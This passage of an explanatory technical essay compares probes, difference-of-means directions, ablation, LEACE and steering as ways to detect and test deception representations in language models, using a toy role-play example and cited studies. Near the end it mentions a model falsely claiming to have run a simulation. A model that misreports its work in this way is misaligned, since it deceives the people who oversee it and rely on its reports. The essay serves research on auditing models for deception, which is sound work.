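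They tested different directions on pictures of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could rely on either the bird or the background. Fel and colleagues penalized reliance on the background along a chosen direction, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A good direction should force the classifier to use the bird. They chose each direction v to maximize

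```
R²(v) · V(v)^γ
```

where R² is the squared correlation between the background and the activations along v, V is the variance of the activations along v, and γ sets how much variance counts. With γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the result is a least-squares probe. With γ = 1 it is the difference of means, and as γ grows it approaches the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever the cause. In the role-play example, if D and R both have variance 1, the probe's direction has an R² of 1 and a variance of 0.5, while the true direction has an R² of 0.5 and a variance of 2. The probe's direction scores higher at γ = 0 and the true direction at γ = 1.

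The least-squares probe gave the lowest accuracy, about 61 per cent with a linear classifier and 63 per cent with a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ gave variance more weight, leveled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. The difference of means was on this plateau, although the nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 points more accurate near γ = 1.5 than with the difference of means. Fel and colleagues suggest that activations barely vary along the least-squares probe's direction, so a classifier penalized for using it can still use the background along other directions.

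This supports using the difference of means to measure reliance, but the conditions were favorable because the concept was a background, which the researchers could swap while keeping the same bird. Nobody can yet add deception to a text while keeping everything else the same.

### When the probe is the better choice

The probe's weight on h2 helps detection. In the role-play example, suppose deception is either 0 or 1 and role-play has a standard deviation of 1. The probe computes h1 − h2 and identifies every deceptive text. A detector based on the difference of means uses only h1, which reflects both deception and role-play, so its AUROC is 0.76. A developer choosing which of a million conversations to read should use the probe. Pahde and colleagues' finding that probes separated the pictures better is consistent with this.

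Differences of means also include everything else that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose a researcher collects deceptive texts by asking a model to play a dishonest character, and honest texts by asking it ordinary questions. If role-play is on average one unit higher in the deceptive set, the difference of means is (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), while the best probe is still (1, −1). Moving one unit along the difference of means changes the readout of h2 by 0.45, so this direction now raises a false alarm about a readout that depends only on role-play.

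The probe avoids this problem only because h2 measures role-play perfectly. If the activations were noisy, role-play would raise the probe's deception score, since role-play and deception occur together in its training examples. The probe would then flag harmless fiction as deceptive. Neither method can separate deception from something that always accompanies it in the examples.

Matching examples carefully helps both. Fel and colleagues state that the difference of means requires a concept to shift activations in a fixed direction while other factors are controlled. Mehrafarin and Konstas came closer to meeting this condition than most, because they could compare successful and unsuccessful activations from the same question. For deception, an auditor could compare honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt, but the instruction or incentive that produces the dishonest answer will usually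 change other things too. The auditor can check for this by adding examples that separate deception from those other changes, such as honest role-play and deception without role-play.

### Ablation

Researchers can also test what a model relies on by changing its activations and running the rest of the network. Ablation removes a direction from the activations, and steering adds one. Both give stronger evidence than a probe's score because they show how the change affects the output. But both need a direction, so an error in that direction carries over to their results.

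The next table shows three ways of removing deception in the role-play example. LEACE subtracts the probe's estimate of the concept along the difference of means.

| What the auditor removes | h1 becomes | h2 becomes | Readout of h2 | Readout of h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | D + R | R | R | D + 2R |
| The probe's direction | D/2 + R | D/2 + R | D/2 + R | D + 2R |
| The true direction | 0 | R | R | R |
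| D, using LEACE | R | R | R | 2R |

Removing the probe's direction repeats both of the probe's earlier errors. It changes the readout of h2, which never depended on deception, and leaves unchanged the readout of h1 + h2, which did. It also adds deception to h2, which had none. Both activations then contain half of the deception signal, so a new probe could still detect it. Fel and colleagues prove that, in general, removing a probe's direction disables that probe but leaves information that another linear probe can use, unless the direction coincides with the pattern.

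Removing the true direction eliminates deception, but it also deletes the role-play in h1. The readout of h1 + h2 then changes even for an honest piece of fiction, and an auditor could mistake this for reliance on deception. LEACE avoids that here by using the filter and the pattern together. The probe estimates how much deception there is, and the difference of means gives the direction in which to subtract it. Subtracting h1 − h2 along (1, 0) leaves exactly R in both h1 and h2.

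LEACE shares the weaknesses of the quantities it is computed from, so with the confounded direction (2, 1) it would also remove some role-play. It removes only what a linear probe can detect, and a network with nonlinear later layers may still be able to use the rest. An ablation that changes nothing is also inconclusive if the same information is available at another layer or token, just as deleting one of several identical columns had little effect on a model that could use the others.

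### Steering

In steering, a researcher pushes the activations towards a concept and observes how the model's behavior changes. In the role-play example, a push along (1, 0) adds only deception, while a push along the probe's weights also subtracts role-play. A change in behavior after the second push could therefore come from the added deception or the reduced role-play.

Mehrafarin and Konstas show that steering can greatly improve accuracy, but that its success can be narrow. For each question, they took the average of the activations that had led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the activations at the end of a prompt asking for an immediate answer to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent in LLaMA and from 52 to 86 per cent in Qwen, higher than when the models reasoned step by step. Rotating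 towards the average of the unsuccessful activations instead reduced accuracy to 9 and 16 per cent, which shows that the gain did not come from merely disturbing the network.

But when they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared. Accuracy was 46 per cent in LLaMA and 50 per cent in Qwen, even though they tested the average on the same questions they had built it from. So a difference that is stable across a task may not control the model. The successful directions also depended on knowing the right answers, which the researchers had used to sort the activations. There is often no answer key for deception, and a general "deception direction" would be more like the average over a task than a direction made for one question.

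Strong interventions can also break the model. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the activations fully towards the successful average at every generated token, instead of once before the answer, accuracy fell to 6 per cent in both models. If an auditor pushed that hard along a deception direction, the model might make false statements simply because it could no longer answer properly. The effect should at least grow smoothly as the push increases from a small size, and pushes of the same size in unrelated directions should not produce it. Even then, steering shows only that changing the activations can produce the behavior, not that the model ordinarily produces it that way.

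Anthropic's white-box section on Mythos 5.1 reports no ablation or steering of the representations it describes. For the invented simulation, researchers could remove the representation that no simulation took place and count how often the model still claimed to have run one. If the claim were just as common, the model would probably not need that representation to make it. If the claim became rarer, the researchers would still have to check that the model could describe simulations it had run, because the ablation might have removed what it needed to write about simulations at all.
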